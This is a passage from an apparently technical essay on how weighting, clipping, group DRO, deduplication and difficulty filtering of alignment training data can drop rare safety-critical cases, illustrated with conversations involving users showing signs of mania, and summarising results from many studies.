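Developers often limit this noise by clipping, which replaces each weight with $\min(w, c)$ for some cap $c$. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) notes that clipping usually reduces variance but increases bias, meaning that the weighted average no longer matches the target. In the example, a cap of 10 would raise the effective sample size from about 11,000 to 92,600 and cut the rare conversations' share from 9.1% to 1.0%. The other conversations' weights would not change. Clipping reduces only the largest weights, which belong to the most critical examples if the developer has weighted for severity.

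A harsher form of clipping discards every example whose weight exceeds the cap. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) analyzes this version and recommends a higher cap for larger samples, where variance matters less than bias. With any cap below 100, this form of clipping would remove all 100 mania conversations, which the weighting was meant to emphasize.

A similar problem has occurred in training reasoning models, where the weight is the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated the text. A common algorithm ignores tokens whose ratio moves too far from 1. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on one such model, observes that words like "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" were rare, often marked a turning point in the reasoning, and tended to have high ratios. Its developers switched to capping the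 weights so that every token still contributed. Although this case involves rare words rather than emergencies, it shows that a routine stability measure can suppress uncommon but important material.

### Why weights can fade during training

Weighting may also have little effect on a neural network by the end of training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), this effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

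When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This suggests that once a developer has selected a subset, weighting may be a poor way to make up for the dropped examples.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. Let an example's margin $m$ be how strongly the model favors the correct answer. Under the usual classification losses, the loss on an example with a large margin is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight only shifts the margin:

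$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

Giving an example a weight of 100 has the same effect as lowering its margin by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If the model can classify every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by increasing all its margins without limit, so a fixed shift of 4.6 matters less and less. The final boundary then depends on the positions of the examples closest to it, not on their weights.

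Weights still affect how quickly the model reaches its final boundary. For linear models, Xu and colleagues bound the distance from that boundary by a quantity inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves the bound. Weights also have a permanent effect when the model cannot classify all the data correctly, when training stops early, or when strong regularization limits the size of the model's parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, did not.

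Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the shape of the loss. They replaced its exponential tail with one that falls more slowly as the margin $m$ grows, such as $1/m$. Since $w/m = 1/(m/w)$, a weight $w$ of 100 now divides the margin by 100 instead of subtracting 4.6 from it, so the weight still has an effect however large the margins become. On unbalanced image datasets, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy, the standard loss.

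In their theory, the best weights are also larger than the importance ratio. For a class that is 10 times too rare, the best weight in their simplified linear setting is about 10³, or 1,000. Discarding examples from the common classes until all classes were equal in size is much simpler and was also a strong competitor, so dropping data can help rare cases if the developer drops the right data.

### Fine-tuning language models

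None of these experiments involved training a large language model on alignment data, but the effect of weighting would probably fade less there, for two reasons. First, developers usually fine-tune for only a few epochs. When Byrd and Lipton tested BERT, an early language model, on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT on such tasks for three or four. Second, a model that learns from demonstrations cannot predict every word with certainty, because most requests have many acceptable responses.

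Preference training is closer to the conditions under which example weights lose their effect. DPO treats each pair as a choice between two responses, and its loss has the exponential tail that Xu and colleagues analyze. If a developer trains a large model for many passes over a small set of pairs, the model may learn to rank all of them correctly, and the weights may then matter much less.

Recent methods for weighted fine-tuning mostly set weights from the model's own predictions. *PriFT* (2026) gives the general form, in which the loss on each token is multiplied by a nonnegative weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives standard training. The methods differ in which examples they weight more heavily. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that giving full weight to examples the model has already mastered adds noise and slows learning on those it hasn't. *DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and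 colleagues, 2026) compares two schemes: one raises the weight of high-loss examples to help the model learn the new task, and the other lowers it to keep the model from forgetting old skills.

A rare case could count more or less than an ordinary one, depending on how the weight is calculated from the loss. If the weight is proportional to $e^{\text{loss}}$, a mania conversation with a loss of 3 counts about 7.4 times as much as an ordinary one with a loss of 1. If the weight is proportional to $e^{-\text{loss}}$, it counts about a seventh as much. *DRIVE* moves gradually from the second scheme to the first and adds a bonus for examples whose features differ from the rest. The bonus would give more weight to unusual emergencies, but also to unusual requests that have nothing to do with safety.

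*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that some schemes that update such weights as the model changes heavily sharpen the distribution it learns, concentrating it on fewer responses. Fixed weights lead the model toward the data distribution multiplied by the preferences of a frozen reference model. If that reference model almost never mentions medication when asked for a resignation letter, the words that make the recorded response safe could get very little weight. Hu and colleagues give the reference model extra information, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem, so that it can recognize a good response.

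Safety training can use token weights more directly. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) derives these weights from a model that has already had preference training, which stands in for an ideally safe one. The weights emphasize the parts of a refusal that matter most, but they do not make a rare type of emergency count for more than a common one.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

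Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. The developer divides the data into groups and looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x)\right]$$

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$. At each step, it draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. If two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 2.0 and 0.5, then with a step size of 0.01, the first group's weight is about 4.5 times the second's after 100 updates of each.

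Sagawa and colleagues tested this on bird photographs (Waterbirds), celebrity portraits (CelebA) and sentence pairs (MultiNLI). Each dataset has a small group that breaks a pattern in the rest of the data, such as blond men in CelebA, where most blond people are women. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the researchers tuned each method. The fixed weights are the inverse of group size.

| Dataset | Smallest group's share | Standard training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
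|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points under group DRO. Its gains on the worst group also depended on regularization. When the researchers trained to convergence on CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, so no group had a high training loss for group DRO to reduce. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 25.0% with ordinary training and 88.3% with group DRO.

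Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example. If nobody has noticed the signs of mania in a resignation conversation, the conversation goes in the writing group, where its high loss barely changes the average. Even with perfect labels, the algorithm weights groups by their loss without considering how harmful errors would be, so a group of difficult but harmless tax questions could take weight away from emergencies that the model handles slightly better.

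*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to preference training. A 2-billion-parameter language model trained with group weights on survey answers from five countries did better on the worst-served country than a model trained without them. In simulations, the method also beat weights based on group size, which correct for imbalance but not for some groups being harder to learn. Each country contributed between 309 and 712 survey questions, so none was rare in the way safety-critical cases are.

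A more recent test was less encouraging. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) used automatic clustering to find six groups in preference data about emotions, then changed the mix of groups at test time. Group weighting alone barely changed worst-group accuracy, which was 76.8% against 76.2% for ordinary DPO on one small model and 83.4% for both methods on another. Worst-group accuracy on the first model rose to 81.7% when they also trained it to withstand small changes in the prompts and errors in the preference labels. The clusters may not have matched the differences that mattered, which is a risk for any developer who uses clustering to avoid labeling groups by hand.

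Jian and Yang also derive a bound on how far the trained model's parameters can be from the best ones. Under simplifying assumptions, the bound is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size. If the mania conversations are the smallest group and selection cuts them from 100 to 10, the bound becomes about 1.8 times larger.

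## Deduplication and which copy survives

Deduplication sorts the pool into groups of near-duplicates, which are examples whose similarity score exceeds a set threshold, and usually keeps one from each group. It does not need a target sample. Anywhere from a handful to nearly all of the 100 conversations with manic users might survive, depending on what the method counts as a copy and how many copies each kind of conversation has.

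### Why developers remove copies

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word passage about wedding design repeated 61,036 times in C4, a collection of web text for pretraining. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without its duplicates. When the models generated text without a prompt, 1.9% of tokens from the model trained with duplicates belonged to long passages copied from the training data, compared with between 0.1% and 0.2% after deduplication.

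Copies also distort evaluation. About 4.6% of C4's validation examples had a near-duplicate in the training set, so a model could score well on them by memorizing. Removing copies shrank the datasets by up to 19%, so training took less compute, and the models predicted new text at least as well as before.

Lee and colleagues also found that the deduplicated models were worse at predicting text that had copies in the training set, but about as good as the original at predicting text that had none, which is mildly reassuring about unique examples. Much of the near-duplicate text they saw in C4 was computer-generated and identical except for details such as names and dates. However, they did not focus on the nature of the removed text, and they state that they did not investigate deduplication's negative consequences.

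### What counts as a copy

Exact matching looks for identical text. Lee and colleagues searched for any run of 50 or more tokens that appeared in more than one example, then cut the run from one of them and kept the rest of that example. They warn that this could remove an attribution but leave the attributed content. Similarly, if many good responses to suicidal users in alignment data end with the same long paragraph about crisis lines, this method could strip the paragraph from nearly all of them.

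MinHash finds texts that share most of their wording. It breaks each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both. Comparing every pair directly would take too long, so MinHash gives each text a short signature made of hashed sequences. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 numbers per text in 450 blocks of 20. Two texts become a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one block. For texts with Jaccard similarity $s$, this happens with probability

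$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

The chance that two texts are flagged as a possible match is 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7, and 1.6% at 0.6. The researchers then confirmed each match by checking that turning one text into the other would change less than a fifth of its tokens.

A small change lowers the similarity score much less in a long text than in a short one. Changing one word in the middle of a 12-word question leaves only 3 of 13 distinct sequences in common, a similarity of 0.23, so MinHash keeps both versions. But if one of two otherwise identical 400-word requests for a resignation letter adds 20 words about stopping lithium and not sleeping, their similarity is 0.93. MinHash would almost certainly match them and might keep the version without the warning signs. Two real users would hardly ever write such similar requests, but a developer who generates conversations from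 templates could easily produce them. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset of prompts for image generators, rejects MinHash because the dataset's synthetic prompts often had the same phrasing but differed in critical details.

Grouping can further broaden what counts as a duplicate. Lee and colleagues linked every matching pair and treated each connected set as one group. If an ordinary letter request matches one that mentions poor sleep, and the second matches a third that mentions poor sleep and lithium, all three end up in the same group even if the first and third don't match.

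Semantic deduplication compares meaning. The standard method is SemDeDup, which Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, designed for web-scale data. It has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each example with a pretrained model.
2. Divide the embeddings into clusters, so that the method only has to compare examples within the same cluster.
3. Within each cluster, treat examples as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above a threshold.
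4. From each group of duplicates, keep the example farthest from the center of the cluster and delete the rest.

Abbas and colleagues used SemDeDup to remove half of a set of 440 million captioned images, and a model trained on the rest lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. With 37% removed, average accuracy across 24 tests rose, although results on individual tests ranged from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 15.3. On the C4 text dataset, a model trained on the 80% of the data that SemDeDup kept matched one trained on the 96% that MinHash kept. SemDeDup mainly removed templated pages that differed in a name or place when its threshold was strict, but at looser thresholds it also removed separately written advertisements for the same brand of shoes.

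The researchers set the threshold by trial and error to reach the dataset size they wanted. It therefore mostly reflects that target size and does not establish that a model would learn the same thing from the deleted examples as from the remaining ones.

### How the rare share changes

Suppose the 99,900 common conversations in the pool come in groups of ten near-duplicates, while the 100 rare ones are all unique. Deduplication leaves 9,990 common conversations and all 100 rare ones, so the rare share rises from 0.1% to about 1%. A developer who randomly draws 10,000 of the remaining 10,090 conversations would expect to keep 99 rare ones, compared with 10 without deduplication.

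Now suppose the common conversations come in pairs and the rare ones form 5 groups of 20. Deduplication leaves 49,950 common conversations and 5 rare ones, so the rare share falls to 0.01%. A random draw of 10,000 would keep one rare conversation on average and miss all five about a third of the time.

For a case that is rare both before and after, the change is roughly

$$\text{new share} \approx \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{average group size of common cases}}{\text{average group size of rare cases}}$$

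The first situation seems more likely in logs of real conversations, where many people make the same simple requests and few emergencies are worded alike. The second is more likely when a developer has noticed a shortage of emergencies and generated 20 variants of each of five examples to correct it. Deduplication then removes most of those variants.

How much the model loses in that case depends on the variants. If they are rewordings, the five survivors contain most of the information but carry a twentieth of the original weight in training. Deleting copies therefore changes both how much a case counts and how many versions of it the model sees. *SoftDedup* (2024) lowers the weight of duplicated text instead of deleting it. *FineWeb2* (2025), the report on a multilingual pretraining dataset, removes copies and then repeats some surviving documents, using the original number of copies as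 a guide.

Extra copies of scarce text can also be useful. *Corpora deduplication or duplication in Natural Language Processing of few resourced languages?* (2026) reports an experiment in deliberately duplicating a small collection of text in Nahuatl, a Mexican language. On a semantic similarity test, the score of Word2Vec, an older method for learning word meanings, rose from 0.357 to 0.483, while the score of another method, GloVe, fell. Neither is a modern language model, so this is weak evidence about alignment data.

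### Near-identical prompts with opposite answers

The questions "Can my dog eat cooked carrots?" and "Can my dog eat cooked onions?" differ by one word, but carrots are safe for dogs and onions are poisonous. Semantic deduplication that compares only the prompts might treat them as duplicates. If it deletes the onion question, the model loses the warning and the evidence that the answer depends on the vegetable. If it deletes the carrot question, the model may learn to warn against vegetables in general.

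Kim, Jung and colleagues (*Safe-Embed*, 2024) measured how close unsafe prompts are to safe near-copies in 11 embedding models. They had GPT-4 make five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts by changing a few words, then recorded how similar the closest version was to the original. The models' averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the average for two random prompts and 1 means identical. In ordinary cosine similarity, that is about 0.68 to 0.91.

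Five of the 11 averages are above 0.8, the threshold that *Fine-T2I* uses for prompts, and none is above 0.95. A developer who used one of those five models with a threshold of 0.8 could merge many pairs that need opposite responses. The averages may understate the problem, because some of GPT-4's safe versions changed much more than a few words. The effect of a given threshold also depends on the model. Random prompts had an average similarity of 0.72 with one of the 11 models and 0.09 with another.

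In a separate set of hand-written pairs, Kim and colleagues found that the models were worst at separating questions about historical facts from requests to justify the same events. The models also did poorly when only the context differed, as with stealing a car in a video game and stealing one in real life, but did better with figurative language. The resignation letter is closer to the pairs they found difficult, because the request is ordinary and only the surrounding details make it dangerous.

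Comparing whole conversations, including the responses, should help, because the two answers about dogs differ in what they tell the user to do. Abbas and colleagues compared images without their captions, and ignoring responses is the equivalent shortcut for alignment data. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which describes safety classifiers for Southeast Asian languages, takes labels into account by removing examples whose label, safe or unsafe, is easy to predict from individual words. If nearly all prompts containing "kill" are unsafe, another unsafe one adds little, but a safe question about how to kill a frozen computer program is worth keeping.

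*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that contrasting pairs are valuable in alignment data. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions on the same topics. When they added pairs of similar harmful and benign prompts to the training data, wrongful refusals on 1,539 new benign prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the matching harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The training sets differed in other ways too, so the pairs may not account for the whole change. The researchers also did not test what happens when deduplication deletes one prompt from a pair.

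### Choosing the survivor

Once a method has found a group of duplicates, it needs a rule for which one to keep. SemDeDup keeps the example farthest from the cluster center, a rule still used in work such as *IronViT* (2026), a report on training image models. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) instead keeps the video with the highest resolution. A developer could also choose by quality score.

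The choice of which copy to keep can matter a lot for a rare case. Suppose a group contains nine ordinary letter requests and one from a user with signs of mania. Keeping one request at random would save the rare one 10% of the time. SemDeDup's rule would probably keep it if the details about lithium and sleep move its embedding away from the center, but the rule would also favor a garbled copy of an ordinary request.

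The choice of which copy to keep barely changes average accuracy. Abbas and colleagues cut their image data to 40% and compared three rules for making that choice. Accuracy on ImageNet was 66.90% when they kept the examples farthest from the center, 66.90% when they chose at random, and 66.73% when they kept the examples nearest the center.

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether deduplication affects groups of people differently. They trained three versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images. The first was trained on all 375 million images still available, the second on the half that SemDeDup kept, and the third on a half chosen with a new rule for which copy to keep. Overall performance hardly changed. On ImageNet, the correct label was among the model's top five guesses 89.9% of the time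 with all the data and 89.7% with either half.

The researchers then tested the models on photographs of people in 52 classes, mostly occupations. For each class, they measured how much more often the model recognized members from one of two groups than from the other. The table gives the average gap over all classes and then the gap for the worst class, both in percentage points.

| Groups compared | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
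|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine presentation | 10.4 / 30.3 | 11.3 / 34.6 | 10.9 / 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 / 35.4 | 11.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 / 26.8 | 5.9 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 / 25.2 | 9.6 / 24.8 | 8.7 / 15.3 |

SemDeDup widened both the average and the worst gender gaps. For skin tone, the average gap grew while the worst gap shrank, and the age gaps narrowed slightly. A second test, which used captions such as "a photo of a smart person" to search a set of faces, also showed more gender imbalance after SemDeDup and mixed results for race and age.

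FairDeDup changes only which copy survives. The developer writes a list of descriptions, here 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity. Within each cluster, the method tracks how closely the images it has kept so far match each description. When it reaches the next group of duplicates, it finds the description with the lowest average match and keeps the image that fits that description best. This reduced the gender and skin-tone gaps relative to SemDeDup in every row of the table, but widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people.

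Slyman and colleagues tested the effect on the data itself by deduplicating a labeled set of photographs ten times with different random clusterings. The share of people not labeled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. The shares for darker skin and for people who were not middle-aged also fell slightly. This supports the premise that selection removes less common cases at a higher rate, but the effect is small. These groups also made up between a third and a half of the images, so the result is little evidence about a case that makes up 0.1%.

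The study is from 2024 and tests only image models. It reports one trained model for each dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. For alignment data, the new rule would need descriptions such as "a user with signs of mania". It could not protect examples of an emergency that nobody had described or whose signs the embedding missed.

In later experiments on text, *FineWeb2* compared models trained on data before and after MinHash deduplication in several languages. Deduplication improved performance in most of them, but the size of the gain varied widely and had no clear relation to how much text a language had. This is some evidence against the idea that deduplication mainly hurts rare material, although a language with little text on the web is very different from a rare emergency. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tried semantic deduplication on about 100 million web documents but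 set it aside because it took too much computing. NVIDIA now includes SemDeDup in its text-processing software, so developers can readily use it, although these studies did not measure its effect on rare groups in text.

### Duplicates for larger models

Whether two examples are redundant also depends on the model that trains on them. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the gradients of 1,000 web texts with those of altered versions, made by translating the texts into Chinese, French or German, dropping words, swapping characters, or changing the capitalization. In weaker models, the gradients of some altered texts were no more similar to the original's than those of unrelated English texts were. In more capable models, the gradients of the two versions were more closely aligned, so training on both was more like training on one of them twice.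 The researchers expect the same of paraphrases but did not test them.

Their theory expresses this as an effective number of examples. If $n$ examples cover $K$ distinct meanings equally, and $\rho$ is the similarity between gradients of examples with the same meaning, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1 for a weaker model and 0.9 for a stronger one (both values are invented), the 100 rare conversations that form 5 groups of 20 are equivalent to about 34 independent examples for the weaker model and about 5 for the stronger one. Cutting each group to a single conversation would therefore discard much more information for the weaker model, though the emergencies would lose weight in training in both cases.

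Near-duplicates also become more common as a dataset grows. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million web documents and found that in samples of more than about 10 million, the similarity between a document and its nearest neighbor rose much faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a synthetic dataset, this happened at about a tenth of that size. A similarity threshold that works on a small trial sample may therefore delete a much larger share of the full pool, especially if the pool contains a lot of synthetic text.

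In the training experiments, repeated data did little harm to the smallest models but raised error more as models got larger. All the models were tiny by current standards, with 34 to 344 million parameters, and the experiments used exact repeats as a stand-in for texts with the same meaning, so it is still uncertain how much translations or paraphrases would harm a large model.

These results give developers of large models a reason to use looser thresholds and remove more. But a looser threshold on embeddings also merges more pairs like the carrots and the onions. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for filtering pretraining text, argues that even a fixed cut-off of 0.95 deletes too much near the boundary, and replaces it with a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00. Gradients may be a better test of redundancy for alignment data, because they also reflect the response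 and so should differ between two conversations with opposite answers. Computing a gradient for every example takes a lot of compute, but a developer could do it only for the pairs that an embedding model has marked as duplicates.

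## Telling a rare case from a bad example

The second premise is that selection removes valid examples as well as errors. Suppose the pool contains two preference pairs about resignation letters. In one, the user has stopped taking lithium, and the annotator rightly preferred a response that raises this before turning to the letter. In the other, the user shows no sign of illness, and a careless annotator preferred a response that questions his mental health instead of helping. A model trained on thousands of ordinary letter requests will assign both preferences a low probability, so a filter that removes low-probability preferences may remove both.

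### Why a learner should fit both

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical argument for learning from both kinds of example. It treats data as a mixture of subpopulations, with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, can be grouped by species and by whether the bird is close up, in foliage or in the sky. The learner isn't given the frequencies, and it often can't predict the right label for a subpopulation until it has seen an example.

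Suppose a subpopulation appears exactly once among $n$ training examples. If its true frequency is about $1/n$, learning its label lowers the average error by about $1/n$. But it may be far rarer, and appear only because there are so many rare subpopulations that a few were bound to be sampled. Learning its label then gains almost nothing. A learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example. If it ignores all such examples, it loses the useful ones too, so it has to fit them all to get close to the lowest possible error.

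Feldman's main result puts a price on each one the learner fails to fit:

$$\text{error} \ \ge\ \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong}\big]$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. In this case $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that fits none of these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error, which is about 15% if there are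 ten equally common labels.

The argument also applies to labels that may be wrong. If the recorded label of a once-seen example is still the most likely to be right, the learner should fit it, but failing to do so adds less error when the margin of confidence is smaller. With two possible labels and a 70% chance that the recorded one is right, the margin is 0.4, so each unfitted example adds 40% as much expected error as it would if its label were certain. In a common subpopulation, other examples reveal the right answer, and fitting a wrong label can do harm. If the pool contains many correct answers about mixing vinegar and bleach, a developer can spot the question-answer pair that recommends mixing them and lose nothing by removing it.

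It is unclear which of these descriptions fits the 100 conversations with manic users. If the model treats them as one subpopulation, they are 100 times as common as a once-seen case in a pool of 100,000, and an error among them should stand out. But Feldman notes that subpopulations depend on how the learner represents the data and need not match categories people would recognize. The model may represent a manic user who wants a resignation letter very differently from one who wants help with a loan application, so the 100 conversations could be 100 subpopulations with one example each.

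The theory also concerns average error, which limits its use for safety. For a subpopulation much rarer than $1/n$, Feldman finds no significant benefit from fitting the example. Suppose one conversation in a million involves carbon monoxide poisoning. A pool of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a model that always mishandles such conversations makes only one more error per million. Deleting the example would therefore barely change average error. The reason to keep it is the severity of the error, which Feldman's model leaves out.

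### A test on images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on photographs. They defined a training example's memorization score as the probability that a model gives the example its recorded label when trained with it, minus that probability when trained without it. To estimate these scores for ImageNet, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data.

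About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. The researchers looked through the high-scoring images and found a mixture of unusual but valid pictures and mislabeled or meaningless ones. Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing a random 32%, so deleting the errors did not make up for losing the valid examples. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test images, 2.6% of the test set, for which accuracy depended heavily on one particular training image.

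This is good evidence that a filter based on surprise removes useful examples along with errors. But the 0.8-point difference is modest, and the networks learned from these images alone. A language model starts alignment training with extensive knowledge from pretraining, so it may need fewer examples of each rare case.

### Discarding difficult preference pairs

The best evidence for discarding comes from preference training. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, researchers split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and used each model to score the pairs it had not seen. The score is the DPO loss:

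$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The margin $m$ measures how far training on other pairs has moved the model toward the preferred response. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 1.31 at a margin of −1. The researchers repeated the procedure three times, averaged the losses, and trained the final model on the half of the pairs with the lowest loss, from easy to difficult.

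This measure is closely related to Feldman and Zhang's. Both measures depend on how well a model predicts a label without having seen it, and both give high scores to errors and to valid exceptions. If training on the other half of the pool mostly teaches the model to score a finished letter above a cautious question, both resignation pairs could have a margin of −1 and a loss of 1.31.

The gains were large. The table shows results for two models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

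| Model | Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | All | 12.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Easiest half | 28.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | All | 15.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Easiest half | 25.3% | 48.8% |

Win rates rose by about 16 and 10 percentage points. The filtered models tended to write longer responses, which judges often favor, but the gains were still 12.0 and 6.7 points after correcting for length.

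The researchers argue that most of the difficult pairs are beyond the model's abilities, not mislabeled. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the most difficult 40% of pairs, performance did not recover. This doesn't rule out many wrong labels, because if 30% of those pairs were mislabeled, swapping all of them would correct the 30% and corrupt the other 70%. In the researchers' own examples, pairs near the point where performance began to fall had correct labels but involved long sums or translation from Japanese to Filipino, while at least two of the three most difficult pairs had wrong labels. The filter therefore removes valid examples as well as errors, as the second premise says, and the model still does better on average.

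AlpacaEval 2 was very unlikely to reveal a loss on rare safety-critical cases. It has 805 prompts, so one response can change the win rate by at most 0.12 percentage points. OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages shows signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 805 messages would contain an average of 0.08 such messages. The judge would also have to detect the signs and prefer the response that addressed them. The researchers' other tests covered chat, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common misconceptions, but not how the model handles emergencies.

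A gain on this benchmark can hide a loss elsewhere. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell by more than half while its win rate more than doubled. The researchers say this happened because many of the discarded pairs involved mathematics and because the model often gave a correct answer in the wrong format. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, accuracy recovered to 28.6%. Two other models lost only 0.8 and 2.4 points. The researchers could find and fix this problem because mathematics has a standard test, but a developer who discards the pairs about manic users probably has no such test.

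### When easy or hard examples help

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, note that some earlier studies of preference data favor easy pairs and others favor hard ones. To separate difficulty from other factors, they assumed access to a perfect reward model and called a pair easy if that model scored the preferred response much higher than the rejected one. Training on easier pairs consistently worked better, especially for smaller models, and the advantage persisted when the scores were noisy. Training on only the easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

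These results support discarding pairs, but probably not the same ones. In the Mistral and Llama study, the gap between two responses' scores from a reward model or GPT-4 was a poor guide to which pairs had a high loss. The choice of difficulty measure matters for a rare case. A perfect reward model would score ignoring the user's medication much lower than raising it, so the lithium pair would count as easy and be kept. A real reward model that fails to detect the signs might score the two responses about equally, so the same pair would count as hard. Removing hard pairs is therefore safer for rare cases if the difficulty measure is accurate on them.

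Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026), in *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)*, analyze mathematically when each strategy helps. They study a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Besides the true boundary, there is one that produced the training labels and one that the filter uses to judge difficulty. Examples near the filter's boundary are hard, and examples far from it are easy. The quality of the labels is the cosine $\rho$ of the angle between the labeling boundary and the true one, and the share of wrong labels is

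$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \rho$$

A cosine of 1 means that every label is right, and a cosine of 0.9 means that about 14% are wrong.

Their theorem applies when data is plentiful and the developer keeps a fixed share of it. When the filter is nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the labels are also nearly perfect. If the labels are flawed, keeping the easiest examples is best, which makes sense because label errors are concentrated near the true boundary. In simulations with a filter that kept hard examples, training on everything was best in three of four settings. Discarding examples helped only when there were many of them and the labels were good.

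Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to interpret results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Training on 1,000 problems selected from a set of 59,000 gave an average score of 56.7%, while training on the whole set gave 53.3%. But on the hardest questions, 1,000 examples gave 28.4%, 10,000 gave 52.1%, and a million gave 64.9%. The researchers suggest that the base model was already good at most of the problems and needed only refinement, but was weak on the hardest ones and needed more data. The figures come from separate studies with different training data, so they are not a controlled comparison. They are still consistent with the worry that the best subset for average performance can be a poor one for the cases a model handles worst.

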